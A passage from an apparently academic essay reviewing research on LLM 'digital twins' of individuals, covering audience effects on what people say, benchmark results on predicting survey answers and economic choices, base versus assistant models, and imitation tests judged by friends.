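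If a participant is equally likely to agree or not when the software finds no difference, the odds of agreement are 1.78 to 1 (a probability of 64 percent) when it finds a difference of one standard deviation, and 3.17 to 1 (76 percent) when it finds a difference of two. Excluding neutral responses, participants' answers matched the software's result on the direction of the difference 71.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

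This result is probably too favorable, because the questions covered the largest differences the software had found for each participant. People also aren't perfect judges of how they come across. One participant found that some profiles were the opposite of his answers, reread the conversations and decided he couldn't dispute the ratings. Another pointed out that the model had taken a joke with his mother literally. Participants chose which chats to share, and several people in the pilot sessions held back the most sensitive ones.

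Koo and colleagues treat no profile as more "authentic" than another, which is a premise of their study, not a finding. Not every participant agreed. One thought the values that stayed the same described her, while those that varied described how she treated different people. Another said he valued achievement much more than his chats suggested. The data are equally consistent with a person having no audience-free self and with a person having settled values but not mentioning all of them to everyone.

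### What a twin would have to learn

If behaviour depends on the situation, a twin needs the situation as an input, along with the person's data and the question:

answer = f(person, question, situation)

The thing to simulate is then a mapping from situations to behaviour. On a scale from −3 (strongly against the charge) to +3 (strongly in favour), Joan's might look like this:

| Situation | What Joan expresses or does |
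|---|---|
| Posting to followers | +2 |
| Staff meeting with her manager | 0 |
| Polling booth | −2 |

The average is 0. A twin that always answered 0 would be right about the staff meeting, where Joan says the least, and two points off in the other two situations. More data from the same three situations would only increase its confidence in that answer.

Earlier, a record of what Ana said to two audiences couldn't reveal her disposition towards the charge. On the present view, nothing was hidden, because saying +1 to colleagues and +3 to friends is part of her disposition. The builder still doesn't know how she would vote, but this is now a matter of missing data rather than a philosophical puzzle.

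To fill an empty row, a model has to infer which situations are alike for this person. This is why the camp's situations are defined by events rather than places. If Joan hedges with her manager and her landlord, who both dislike the charge, the model could learn that she hedges when someone with power over her disagrees. It could then predict what she would say to a new boss. Her behavior in the booth is harder to predict because no one is listening there, so patterns about listeners don't apply.

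Collecting the data for this takes a lot of observation. At the camp, it took 167 hours per child to cover five kinds of event, whereas an archive of posts covers one kind of situation in great detail. Even a varied archive rarely records who the person thought was reading, or what she expected them to think.

### Whether language models can follow such a mapping

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, built a simulation method directly on Mischel and Shoda's theory. The model works in three separate steps:

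1. From a participant's profile, it writes a stable core: five trait scores and a set of if-then rules, such as being less cooperative when there is a risk of betrayal. It doesn't yet know what the task is.
2. From that core and the situation, it describes a temporary state, with scores for things like trust, inner conflict and the fear of being exploited.
3. From that state and the task, it chooses an answer.

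Deng and colleagues tried this on two sets of classic experiments. One set included games in which people choose whether to cooperate, sometimes knowing what the other player has done. The other examined students' private comfort with campus drinking and how comfortable they thought their peers were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the published human results, the method averaged between 0.82 and 0.88 with four models, while the best ordinary prompt for each model scored between 0.75 and 0.82. Leaving out the temporary state lowered the scores more than leaving out the stable core did.

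So it helps to have a model consider how someone would see a situation before it answers. But the scores compare group results, such as the share of people who cooperated, and Deng and colleagues say they weren't trying to recover individuals. A method could match these results and still give every participant the wrong if-then rules. The improvement was also smaller in the drinking study, the one closest to Joan's case, because simpler prompts already reproduced much of the gap between private attitudes and perceived norms.

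Other studies have measured how models change their style depending on whom they are talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models write one speaker's later turns in existing dialogues from everyday conversation, films and radio interviews, then compared them with the originals. In 79 percent of the combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original replies did. Models further trained as assistants generally copied less, but they repeated more names.

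In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found the same imbalance in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Blevins measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a feature when the previous message contained it. After an English-speaking user wrote a negation such as "not", ChatGPT was 21 percentage points more likely than usual to write one too. Users were only 8 points more likely to do so after ChatGPT had. Across nine kinds of small function words, ChatGPT adapted about twice as much as its users, who adapted to it about as much as people adapt to each other. For common nouns the ratio was over three to one, though some of that is expected because a chatbot answers questions about things the user has named. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may copy less.

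Models adapt too little or in the wrong way when the cue is a social group rather than the last message. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from poorer and richer online communities. They gave GPT-5 and three smaller models the first 25 words of each text to complete, and compared the results with the real continuations on 94 measures of style. The models adjusted their style only slightly, and asking them to keep the writer's style made little difference.

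Telling the models the writer's class did change their output, but often into caricature. People in the richer Reddit communities used somewhat longer words than people in the poorer ones. All four models exaggerated this difference, using shorter words than the poorer writers when imitating them and longer words than the richer writers when imitating them. Bassignana and colleagues inferred class from topics such as poverty or golf, so the groups are approximate. Still, the result suggests that adding a line such as "you are now talking to your manager" to a twin's prompt may produce a stereotype of how employees talk to managers instead of an accurate imitation of the person.

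A model that copies its conversation partner also won't necessarily respond as a particular person would. Child 28 became aggressive when other children were friendly, but a model that mirrors whoever is speaking would be friendly back. Ana softens her opinion for her manager but Tom doesn't, so a model that softened everyone's would be wrong about Tom. None of these studies ran the most important test here, which is to vary the audience a twin is told it has and check whether its answers change as the real person's do.

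### Whether a secret ballot has special standing

Many people would object that the voting booth differs from the other rows in Joan's table, because no one can reward or punish her for what she does there and her vote has consequences that a post doesn't. A decision she thinks over alone for a week seems special in the same way. There is some evidence for this in Braghieri's experiment, where students' private answers predicted a choice about real money better than their public answers did. That difference would be hard to explain if all settings had equal standing.

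Defenders of the radical view can reply that which setting matters depends on our purpose. The booth matters to a pollster because elections count what people do in booths. Someone who wants to know whether Joan will speak up at the next staff meeting would learn more from how she acted at the last one. Sometimes the public act is the one that counts, as when a person is bound by a contract they signed, whatever they privately thought. Braghieri's students made their choice about money without other students watching, so it isn't surprising that answers given in similar privacy predicted it better. Some rows of the table are good evidence about other rows, but that doesn't make them the real person.

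Schwitzgebel's work on belief supports part of this reply. In the blog post *two roles for belief attribution* (2017), he argues that saying what someone believes does two jobs, and that these diverge when the person's words and conduct conflict, so we have to give up some of our usual ways of talking about belief. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends putting conduct first, partly because this directs attention to what we ought to care about most, which is how people act in and react to the world. Because that argument depends on our purpose, a linguist or a speechwriter with a different purpose might reasonably put the words first.

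The reply seems right about pollsters and employers, but it is less convincing when Joan herself does the ranking. Suppose a friend puts her posts and her vote side by side and asks which she stands by. She might say that the posts left out what mattered to her, or that she voted selfishly and believes what she posted. Either way, she gives one setting special standing, and she isn't doing it to forecast an election. A defender could add her answer to the table as what she says when a friend asks her to choose. But that row would be unlike the others because it records her judgement of them, and a twin that was right about how she acts with her followers, with her colleagues and in the voting booth could still get it wrong.

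## The view that digital twins capture little of the individual

The first three views disagree about what a person's words contain. On the fourth view, their disagreement hardly matters yet, because current models produce something close to an average person even when given excellent data about an individual. A twin built from Joan's posts could turn out much the same as one built from her private messages.

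Testing this requires data in which the audience stays the same. Suppose people answer one set of questions for researchers, and twins built from those answers predict how the same people will answer another set, again for researchers. If the twins do badly, a change of audience can't be the reason.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

The most hopeful results come from Park and colleagues, whose AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on current issues. In 2024, their paper, then titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the resulting simulations predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers when retested. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people and, according to Peng and colleagues, has raised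 $100 million.

The November 2026 version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the unadjusted share of exact matches. The right-hand column below shows how much each method closes the gap between always guessing the sample's most common answer and the test-retest ceiling.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy, % | Distance covered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 0 |
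| Demographics | 60.4 | 5 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 50 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 67 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Given demographics such as age, race and politics, the model scored only about one point higher than giving everybody the same answer would. But the interviews covered half the distance and the combination covered two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that twins capture little whatever data they use.

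The model's accuracy seems to have come from facts about people's lives. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. A participant who mentions being enrolled in school, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. How people talked mattered much less. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, and when they deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, it fell by only 2.3.

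Predictions of personality scores also improved. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error with demographics was 0.65, no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. With interviews and survey answers, it fell to 0.47. Participants' own scores, taken two weeks apart, differed by 0.30.

The simulations did worse on the economic games, in which participants divided a sum of money, decided how far to trust another player, and chose how much to put into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given only demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and simulations given all the data missed them by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people played again later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21, so their behavior was partly stable, but two hours of interview didn't help the model predict it.

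Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's self-understanding and the values they express, but not how these affect behaviour when money and reputation are at stake. This is close to the view that simulations capture only public performances. But the simulations also chose more like textbook profit-maximisers than the participants did, whatever data they had, and a difference in audience between the interviews and the games would not explain that. We can't tell from the games how much of the failure came from the interviews and how much from the model.

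Peng and colleagues complained that outsiders couldn't check the 2024 result, because the data weren't public and nobody could tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared every interview question with every survey question, 54,694 pairs in all, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. Academic researchers can now apply for access to the survey answers, but not the interviews.

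### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng and colleagues ran the test with the least favorable results for digital twins. They used Toubia and colleagues' Twin-2K-500, which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Between April and June 2025, they invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. Participants said, for example, how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants, or whether they would share a particular article. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, then gave each twin its person's full record and asked it the same new questions.

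| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a digital twin about 500 of a person's answers improved its accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, and by 0.002 over giving it only demographics, a difference that could be chance. The full set of answers improved correlation more, but Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.197 to that between height and intelligence.

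A model with no information about the participants could reach 0.080 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. If one version draws higher answers from both people and the model, their answers will correlate slightly. This probably also accounts for some of the 0.197.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1, which is old by now. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any model or setting was 0.232. The 2026 study *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested a range of models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Toubia and colleagues' original test questions. Most correlations across people were still below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might give. Newer models alone don't seem to have solved the problem, though neither study tested the strongest models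 of late 2026.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked at how the twins went wrong. They describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation. Twins differed from each other less than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from its person's answer, but only 0.175 away from the answer of a model that knew nothing about the person.
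- Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of a model that knew only demographics. A twin with someone's full record therefore resembled a demographic sketch of that person more than it resembled the person.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
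- Ideological bias. Twins were more trusting than their people, of both humans and technology. They were readier to say that others are fair, to pay taxes for healthcare and to accept hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that their people didn't, and more often chose the answer that a textbook would recommend.

The first two comparisons make the twins look somewhat worse than they are. People's answers vary from week to week in ways that no twin could predict. This variation adds to the distance between a twin and its person but not to the distance between two models, so even a good twin might be closer to another model than to a human being.

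Hyper-rationality is the strangest of the five. People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected for them. The twins showed no such tendency in a newly designed study but a strong one in a famous old study, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports similar cases. About 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries some risk, but only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins refused it, depending on the model. People also guess a higher or lower number of African countries when experimenters mention a high or low number first, but several of the models gave the correct answer, 54, nearly every time.

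Park and colleagues checked their own simulations against this list and found many of the problems less severe. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers on 73 percent of questions and those of a model given no information about the person on 64 percent. For simulations built only from demographics, the figures were 61 and 75 percent. Gaps in accuracy between education and income groups also shrank to about the size of the gaps in people's own consistency. Hyper-rationality did not decrease, even with fine-tuning.

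### Why correlations across questions run higher

Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.197 is far below the correlations of 0.8 and above that Park and colleagues report for personality, but Park and colleagues probably calculated theirs across questions, which is a much easier test.

Suppose Ana and Tom rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7: clean tap water matters, the city should charge drivers, and a longer commute would be nice. Ana answers 7, 6 and 1, and Tom answers 6, 5 and 2. A model predicts 7, 5 and 1 for everyone. Across questions, its predictions correlate above 0.98 with Ana's answers and with Tom's, because both like clean water and dislike commuting. On any single question, the model predicts the same answer for Ana and Tom, so its correlation across people counts as 0.

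The same thing happens in real data. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reanalysed Peng and colleagues' studies and, for each participant, correlated everyone else's average answers with that participant's own answers across questions. The mean correlation was 0.415, higher than the 0.350 for the digital twins, even though the twins had the person's full record and the averages ignored the person. Park and colleagues' personality results show a similar pattern. Simulations given only demographics scored 0.73, although their errors were as large as those from predicting the sample average for everyone.

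Accuracy has the same weakness. In all four datasets that *Item-Mean Surrogates* examined, other people's average answer predicted a person's response more accurately than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This explains the 88 percent of the ceiling that Toubia and colleagues reported. When *Item-Mean Surrogates* reconstructed their test, the twins reached 89.0 percent of the ceiling and the average answer reached 92.6 percent.

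The average is a fair check on whether a twin captures anything about the individual, though it isn't a practical alternative to a twin, since computing it means asking people the new question, which twins are supposed to make unnecessary. By that check, the twins captured a little. When the researchers matched each person's predictions to somebody else in the same study, the share of individual variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.44 percent to almost nothing.

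### How much there was to capture

A twin might do badly because people's answers are mostly noise. To find out, *Item-Mean Surrogates* used 49 questions that participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. For each answer, the researchers took the gap between the person and the average and asked how much of it came back the second time. The split was:

gap from the average = general tendency (6.4%) + question-specific tendency (54.8%) + noise (38.8%)

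A general tendency is a habit of answering higher or lower than others on every question. A question-specific tendency is what remains, such as liking jazz and disliking coriander more than most people do. About 61 percent of the variation was stable. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of that part.

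Conservatism is about as general as a political disposition gets, but the split would count it mostly as question-specific. Someone conservative will answer higher than average on some questions and lower on others, and these gaps cancel out when the researchers average them. The split therefore doesn't show that people have hundreds of separate opinions and hardly any general character. The finding that twins miss most of what is stable about people doesn't depend on how much of it is general.

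The twins also failed more on some questions than on others. On ten questions about government policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variation, or about a quarter. On 29 other questions, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The records contain a good deal about people's politics, so one explanation is that a twin does reasonably well when its data are relevant to the question and recovers almost nothing otherwise.

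Other results fit this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asks the same households about work, family, money and how they spend their time. They held back 183 questions and gave the models answers to the rest. Their best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. The held-back questions came from the same survey, so the prompt probably often included answers to related questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, a selection of the data most relevant to personality predicted personality answers nearly as well as the full record did.

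Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, tested simulations on a task further from the data used to build them. They interviewed office workers in depth about how they work, built a simulation of each, and asked both the people and the simulations to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The simulations roughly matched the spread of opinion in the group but failed to reproduce the opinions of the particular people they were based on. The interviews about work apparently didn't provide enough information to predict how each person would respond to something they had never seen.

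The fourth view therefore looks too strong as stated. Park and colleagues' simulations captured a good deal about people's attitudes. But current twins are bad at predicting how a person would answer questions that the data don't already partly answer and, in the economic games, at predicting what people do with money from what they say.

### Better data

Better interviews and questionnaires might fix the problem if the records lack the relevant information, but not if the model fails to use information that is already there. Peng and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by training XGBoost, a standard program that learns patterns from tables of data, on the same records. For each new question, it learned from some participants' answers and predicted the others'. Even with 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The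 twins did as well as XGBoost with about 180 participants, which is rather impressive for a model that had been given nobody's answers to the question.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* ran a similar test with a simpler statistical model, which explained 9.00 percent of the individual variation in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500. The language models explained 4.44 and 5.28 percent. So the records held at least two or three times as much information about people as the twins extracted. But 15.35 percent is only about a quarter of the 61 percent that was stable. Both explanations therefore seem to be right, and even a model that used all the information in these records might still miss most of the person.

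More of the same data probably won't help much. Removing four fifths of an interview made simulations only slightly less accurate, and Kinzinger and Hartmann found that the most informative three quarters of the survey questions gave most of the benefit. Adding a different kind of data is more promising. In Park and colleagues' study, combining interviews with survey answers did about three points better than using either alone, with interviews better on background and work and surveys better on attitudes. Park and colleagues also suggest adding records of what people do, and mention earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from their everyday computer use. Such records might help with choices like those in the games, where self-reports didn't.

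### Fine-tuning

Park and colleagues got their best survey result, 75.2 percent, by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-27B on data from other participants. The model scored 69.0 percent before fine-tuning and only 62.2 percent when fine-tuned with demographics alone, so the gain depended on the richer data.

Elsewhere, fine-tuning made things worse. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on the new studies. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 63 percent of the spread in people's answers to 93 percent. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that the question-specific variation they recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. The wider spread didn't make the twins more like the particular people they simulated, though anyone who checked only the spread would have thought that fine-tuning had corrected the first distortion.

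The difference may be that Park and colleagues' model was trained on other people's answers to the same questions used in the test. A third case supports this explanation. A model that other researchers fine-tuned on 170 social science studies explained 7.57 percent of individual variation in those studies but 0.73 percent in 40 studies it hadn't seen, less than an ordinary model without that training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because light fine-tuning on 500 of the Twin-2K-500 participants also made those twins worse at distinguishing between people. For now, fine-tuning seems most useful to researchers who have already put a question to many people, and they have the least need for twins.

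### Assistant models as a starting point

A more fundamental reply is that nearly everyone has used the wrong kind of model. A base model is a language model trained to continue text by huge numbers of different people. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and be helpful, which makes it an assistant model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that this further training makes the model unfit for simulating people.

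Their argument starts from how a base model continues a conversation. In effect, it has to guess who is speaking:

chance of a reply = sum over possible speakers of (chance that this is the speaker, given the text so far × chance that this speaker would reply that way)

When a language model has read only one line about a late bus, the speaker could be almost anyone, so the model's possible replies vary widely. After a page in which Joan worries about asthma, grumbles about her manager and mentions her drive to work, far fewer speakers fit and the replies narrow towards hers. Kang and colleagues call this binding the model to a person. Training the model as an assistant largely fixes the speaker in advance, so it replies in one helpful, consistent voice whatever the text suggests. When told to play Joan, it imitates her in that voice.

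Kang and colleagues tested seven open models, each in a base and an assistant version, on conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and tasks such as planning a trip. The base models predicted real people's next messages about as well as their own output. The assistant models predicted their own output very well and people's messages much less well. But base models wander off topic, so Kang and colleagues paired the two kinds. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the assistant model picks one but cannot reword it. This combination did best overall.

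The critics' evidence comes largely from assistant models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes this point about studies in which models gave much the same answers whichever identity they were assigned. Kang goes further in a Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), claiming that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from asking assistants to role-play and isn't a limit of language models in general. *SimBench* (2025) suggests a more even split, with base models generally more accurate about groups on questions where people disagree, and assistant models on questions where most people agree.

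But these results concern how people phrase things or how groups divide. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether base models predict individuals better. The researchers gathered transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what the participant did next. Base models predicted behavior better than their assistant versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in the newer Qwen3.5.

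Binz and colleagues then added what they knew about each participant, such as age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This made almost no difference, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, for both base models and assistants. Switching to a base model therefore gives a better model of people in general but, on this evidence, not of a specific person. The test is hard because each transcript already contains the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, and a questionnaire may add little to those. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word, also have little to do with anyone's biography. Still, anyone who thinks base models will fix digital twins needs evidence that they model individuals better.

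Other evidence suggests that assistant models aren't responsible for all of the twins' failures. Park and colleagues' 72.8 percent came from an assistant model. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, which Binz's group had fine-tuned on psychology experiments and which predicts behaviour in new experiments better than its base model does. Their twins performed worse with Centaur than with GPT-4.1.

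### Consequences for the other views

If a twin built from Joan's posts wrongly predicts that she'll vote for the charge, that one error is no evidence for the performance view's explanation, that the twin learned what she tells her followers. Peng and colleagues' twins were often wrong too, even though their participants gave their answers to researchers both times. Showing that the posts caused the error would take two twins of the same person, on the same model, one built from words for a wide audience and one from words for a narrow one.

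The model itself may also bias a twin towards respectable answers. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on outcomes where one answer looked more respectable than another, and the twins' answers seemed to lean towards the respectable one. If a model's answers already favour clean air and public-spirited taxes before it is given any of Joan's writing, her posts push them further the same way, and the fact that she drives to work has to outweigh both. A twin based on her posts could therefore give the same answers as one that made no use of her data.

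The evidence for the disposition view is mixed. About 61 percent of the differences between people's answers last at least a few weeks, so a twin has plenty to learn, and Park and colleagues' interviews show that what people say reveals some of it. But the people interviewed were talking about their own lives in response to an interviewer's questions. The Facebook posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used were much shorter and more scattered. A twin that recovers a tenth of the stable differences from 500 direct answers is unlikely to do better with posts about something else.

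None of this helps much to show whether Joan has a self apart from her audiences, because the retests also kept the same audience. If she has no such self, as the more radical view holds, a twin would also have to learn how her answers change with the audience. Most of the twins in these studies had to learn only how people answer researchers, and even that was difficult.

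## Whether private messages make a better copy

If public posts are performances, private messages might make a better copy of a person. Joan's messages to her sister probably mention the drive to work that she leaves out of her posts. But messages have an audience too, and Koo and colleagues found that people express different values in different chats. Researchers who build twins from private messages have mostly tested the twins by asking the person's friends whether the replies sound right.

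### Replies judged by strangers and by friends

Guo and colleagues built five simulations of the volunteer who had given them ten years of private messages. They gave the simulations and the volunteer the same 60 prompts. Half were small talk, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked about lasting opinions and preferences, such as whether the volunteer prefers big cities or small ones. Judges saw the real and simulated replies in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

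The strangers ranked one simulation's replies above the real ones, by a margin that chance would produce about once in 20 million tries. The friends preferred the real replies even to the best simulation's, by a margin that chance would produce about once in 160 tries. Both figures overstate the evidence because they treat every ranking as independent, although only twelve people made the rankings and all were about one volunteer.

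The strangers' favourite was an unmodified model that retrieved notes about the volunteer's past, but this kind of simulation came near the bottom with friends. Friends most reliably spotted replies from models without fine-tuning. In their comparisons, retrieval plus fine-tuning beat retrieval alone 69 percent of the time and fine-tuning alone 61 percent of the time.

Retrieval's advantage was on opinions, but a plausible opinion isn't necessarily one the volunteer holds. The three models drew on the same archive but gave different answers about films and television: mysteries and science fiction from the fine-tuned model, action and fantasy from the model with retrieval, and mostly science fiction from the combination. Ranking these answers by plausibility doesn't show which best described what the volunteer watches.

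Guo and colleagues started with the most recent year of messages and gradually added earlier ones. The best simulation's replies shared more words with the volunteer's real replies as the archive grew to about eight years, but adding older messages made little further difference, possibly because the volunteer had changed since writing them.

In a larger study, *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 people and recruited 114 judges who each knew the person they were asked about. A judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the person or a model, then decided which it had been. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. Judges also rated how human the replies seemed, from 1 to 7.

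| Who replied | Judged to be the person, % | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4 | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0 | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 42.1 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44.4 | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5 | 4.39 | 5.05 |

A small model fine-tuned on someone's messages fooled judges much more often than larger models that had only a sample chat and a memory of the person's life. Adding memory to the fine-tuned model raised its success rate by only two points, which could be chance, but it clearly helped on personal topics. It may have hurt a little on general topics, because the models sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. Judges also took the real person for a machine in about three chats out of ten,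 so a perfect copy would have scored about 70 percent.

### A twin against the person's own friends

Wellyanto and colleagues added a human competitor. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two players at once, one supposed to be a particular friend and the other imitating that friend, and has ten minutes to decide which is which. The players plan a response to an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, and may not ask personal questions that would give the answer away.

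The researchers simulated their lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt included his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system retrieved 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI.

When the system played against a friend imitating the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this lopsided about 34 percent of the time in the first case and 26 percent in the second. With so few rounds, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if one side had won at least 9 of 10 or 15 of 20.

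Running more rounds might not be enough, because the judges weren't very good. In an earlier study with only human players, they identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. The lead author judged ten all-human rounds and got five right. If people can hardly tell their friends apart in this game, a fairly poor twin could do well in it.

The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several thought the system overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" three times. One friend called the simulated author incompetent, got no reaction, and said the real author "would've pushed back". Another said the real author would have been more proactive. The system seems to have picked up his phrases better than his readiness to argue. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that its instructions to stay on topic may be partly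 responsible.

The archive also covered 2,949 people, including friends, relatives, colleagues and matches on dating apps. The software retrieved passages that resembled the current chat, no matter who the author had been writing to, so a passage written to charm a stranger could shape a reply to an old friend. A builder with Joan's archive would have to decide whether her hedging to her manager should affect how the twin talks to her sister.

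Private archives also contain other people's words. The author had sent only 38.9 percent of the messages in his archive, and the other people in it hadn't explicitly agreed to the use of their messages. Shi and colleagues left out messages from anyone who didn't consent. That protects those people, but the twin then learns only from relationships in which the other person agreed.

### What friends can recognise

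Asking friends whether a reply sounds like someone is a test of performance. A friend knows how the person behaves with that friend, and a twin passes by reproducing that behavior. Shi and colleagues found that familiarity with how the person texts helped judges spot the model. Judges who often texted the person did better, while close friends and siblings who seldom texted them struggled, although they presumably knew a good deal about the person's character.

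The judges in the Personal Imitation Game said much the same about themselves. Of the twelve kinds of clue the researchers identified, most groups relied on four: word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, and the elephant-on-the-roof scenario revealed little about these because nearly everyone wants to save the elephant.

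Friends can even rate a twin lower for giving the right answer. Suppose a friend who knows Joan mainly through her posts asks two twins how she would vote on the driving charge. Both answer in her usual cheerful style, but one says she would vote for it and the other says she would vote against it because she drives to work. The second is right, but the friend would probably choose the first.

The person being simulated could judge the copy instead. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model infer the values of 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month, then answer questions as them. Its predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers to a values questionnaire, though it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants accepted an imitation most readily when it matched both what they would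 say and how strongly they would say it. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

Joan could correct the friend's mistake about her vote. But people's views of themselves don't always match their conduct, and a participant may accept a flattering imitation more readily than an accurate one. In one example, the model inferred that a participant hadn't voted, partly because they had complained of being bored at work on election day. The participant can confirm or deny that inference because it concerns a past event. People find it much harder to say how they would act in a situation they have never faced.

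### Scores for public and interpersonal text

Du and colleagues compared models' performance on public microblog posts, interpersonal Telegram messages and the lines of characters from novels. In one test, they gave models a person's past messages and asked them to pick that person's real reply from four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. In a second test, the models wrote a reply and GPT-5 rated its similarity to the real one from 1 to 5.

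| Model and test | Public posts | Interpersonal messages | Fictional characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, picking the reply, % | 34.9 | 41.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5, picking the reply, % | 46.9 | 77.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, picking the reply, % | 53.9 | 84.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5, writing a reply, 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, writing a reply, 1 to 5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.02 |

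The models were far better at picking the right reply in interpersonal messages than in public posts, but when they had to write the reply themselves, they did worst in interpersonal messages.

Neither result shows much about the effect of audience, because the settings differ in almost everything else. They involve different people writing in different languages, and the models got about 30 past messages per person in the interpersonal setting but 15 in the public one. The wrong options differ too. For public posts, they were real replies by other users, but for interpersonal messages, Du and colleagues describe them as real replies in one place and as written by GPT-5 in another. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could often find the right answer by picking out the one human-written message, without learning anything about the person.

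The interpersonal messages weren't private either, so Du and colleagues compared two kinds of public text. *The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes the collection they came from as covering publicly viewable channels and public chats. It started from about 250 channels on right-wing extremism and cryptocurrency and spread to others through forwarded messages. Half of the channels had at least 864 registered users.

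### An experiment that would isolate the audience

To isolate the effect of the audience, researchers could recruit people willing to share both their posts and their private messages, then build two simulations of each person on the same model. One would get only public text and the other only private text, with the same number of words from the same years.

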